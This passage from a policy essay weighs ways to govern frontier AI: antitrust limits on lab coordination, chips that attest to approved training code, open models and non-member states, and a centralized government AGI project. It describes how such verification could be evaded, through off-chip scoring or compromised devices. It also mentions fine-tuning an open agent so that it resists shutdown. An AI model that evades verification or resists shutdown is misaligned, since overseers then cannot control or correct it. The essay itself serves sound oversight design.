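Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. American competition law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The association argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

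An agreement between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to delay their next models could run into the same objection. A joint technical rule, such as a ban on scoring a model's reasoning, would probably be less open to it, because the companies could still compete on price, quality and speed. If a government imposes the rule, the companies don't need an agreement with one another.

Some critics suspect that leading companies want rules because they can afford to comply. Trent argues in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that slowing the frontier would protect the companies already there from competition. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed to slow it.

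Fixed costs favour large companies. If meeting a standard cost $50 million a year, that would be about 0.2% of OpenAI's revenue at its second-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a company earning $100 million. Lehane would address this by applying the rules only to the handful of laboratories developing the most capable systems. This protects most small companies, but not a new competitor trying to join them. Exempting companies with low revenue would protect the new competitor, but it would also let a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell train a dangerous model without following the rules.

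A rule can be good even if it benefits incumbents. It is more suspicious if it only requires what they already do, because they then have to change almost nothing and the burden falls only on their challengers. A rule that would have delayed the incumbents' own latest models is harder to explain as self-interest.

### Chips that report what they run

Inspectors can't watch every data centre, and rival countries may not let them in. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would move part of the inspection into the chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a small "guarantee processor", attached to each AI chip, that could produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done or will do. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect the chip and the processor. ARIA, the British research agency behind Safeguarded AI,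 commissioned the work.

The guarantee processor could help an inspector check the rule that no scoring program may have access to a model's reasoning. In one possible version, the inspector would read the training program, approve it and compute its digital fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. When the developer loaded a program for training, the processor would compute that program's fingerprint and sign it with a secret key that never leaves the device. The inspector could compare the two numbers without seeing the developer's data. The processor could also block any program that nobody had approved.

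This method suits rules about the computation itself, such as a limit on the number of layers or the total computing power used in a training run. It can't verify that a monitor correctly interprets the model's reasoning or that a data filter screens for the right topics. A developer could also do the forbidden scoring on a different chip, so the records would have to account for every machine involved in training.

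Commercial security chips already do some of this, but Aarne and Petrie think the chips are too weak for agreements between hostile states. Manufacturers design them to resist less determined attackers and rush them to market. A government might also suspect that the country that designed the chip had built in a backdoor. One remedy is to put two processors in each device, one from each rival bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the added cost from, say, 5% to 10%.

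Factories would need watching as well. Aarne and Petrie suggest pulling about one finished device in 1,000 for detailed testing. If somebody has slipped n compromised devices into production and inspectors test a share p of the output, the chance of testing at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If sampling has a one in 1,000 chance of catching any given compromised device, the chance of catching at least one is 63% when there are 1,000 of them and 1% when there are ten. Sampling is therefore useful for enforcing a limit on large training runs, because evading the limit would take many compromised chips. But Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device may be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

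In April 2025 the full system was still a proposal. It required a design that rival states would trust, an enclosure strong enough to resist them, an international body to oversee production, and a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. Governments would also have to find and register powerful chips made before the scheme, which would lack the processor. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could expand fairly quickly but that a very high degree of assurance would take longer. A standard adopted now would therefore have to rely mainly on people reading code and records.

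### Models and developers outside the agreement

Anyone who downloads an openly released model can remove most of its constraints. For example, they can take an agent that accepts shutdown and fine-tune it on tasks that reward it for carrying on. Even filtering out dangerous knowledge only slows them down. A check on such a model therefore has to happen before release and cover what the model does after someone has tried to remove its constraints.

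Lehane expects open models to come increasingly close to today's frontier, but says most of them compete on cost and control. He does not want safety rules for the frontier to become a policy against open models. His position is reasonable while open models are well behind. But if a rule held back the leading closed models for a year and did not apply to open ones, the gap could shrink until the least constrained models were among the most capable.

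Developers in countries outside an agreement pose a similar problem. In July, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would make AI technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Access would matter a lot to a country with no advanced models of its own, but much less to China. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) raises the question of whether Beijing would trust Washington to define the standards. Amodei's plan has a related difficulty, since it seeks China's cooperation on safety while maintaining the export controls that keep advanced chips from China.

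The Toda Peace Institute argues that if the danger is as great as Amodei says, governance can't stop at a coalition of democracies. It proposes a United Nations process on verification, drawing on decades of arms control between states that distrusted each other. But AI training is harder to inspect than missiles, which could be counted, because an inspector has to find a few lines of code that a developer can change between visits.

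An agreement that leaves some developers out may still be worth having. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious actors could probably get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but expect a chip scheme to cover the most powerful models. Such a scheme would help against dangers that only the largest systems pose, but much less against those from a small biological model.

### Putting one government in charge

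A government could end the rivalry between domestic companies by taking over the most advanced AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the United States might run such a project safely, but does not recommend one. The project would need a safety case before each new stage, and a board of technical experts would have binding authority over decisions such as training a new model. Either technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

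Strict requirements like these would delay development even without commercial competitors. Suppose the project plans to increase its computing power 64-fold and must stop for two months at each checkpoint while the board reviews the safety case. A checkpoint at every doubling would mean six reviews and a year of delay, while one at every fourfold increase would mean three reviews and six months. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the leadership to be able to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if the evidence suggests that nobody can do it safely.

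Countries would replace companies as the players in the payoff table. The report treats preventing authoritarian states from dominating through AI as a key priority, so a project that believed its lead was only six months would be under pressure to skip some checkpoints. Partly for this reason, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project develop ways to verify international limits on AI, including controls built into chips. A government could then accept a year's delay more easily, because it could check whether its rivals were waiting too.
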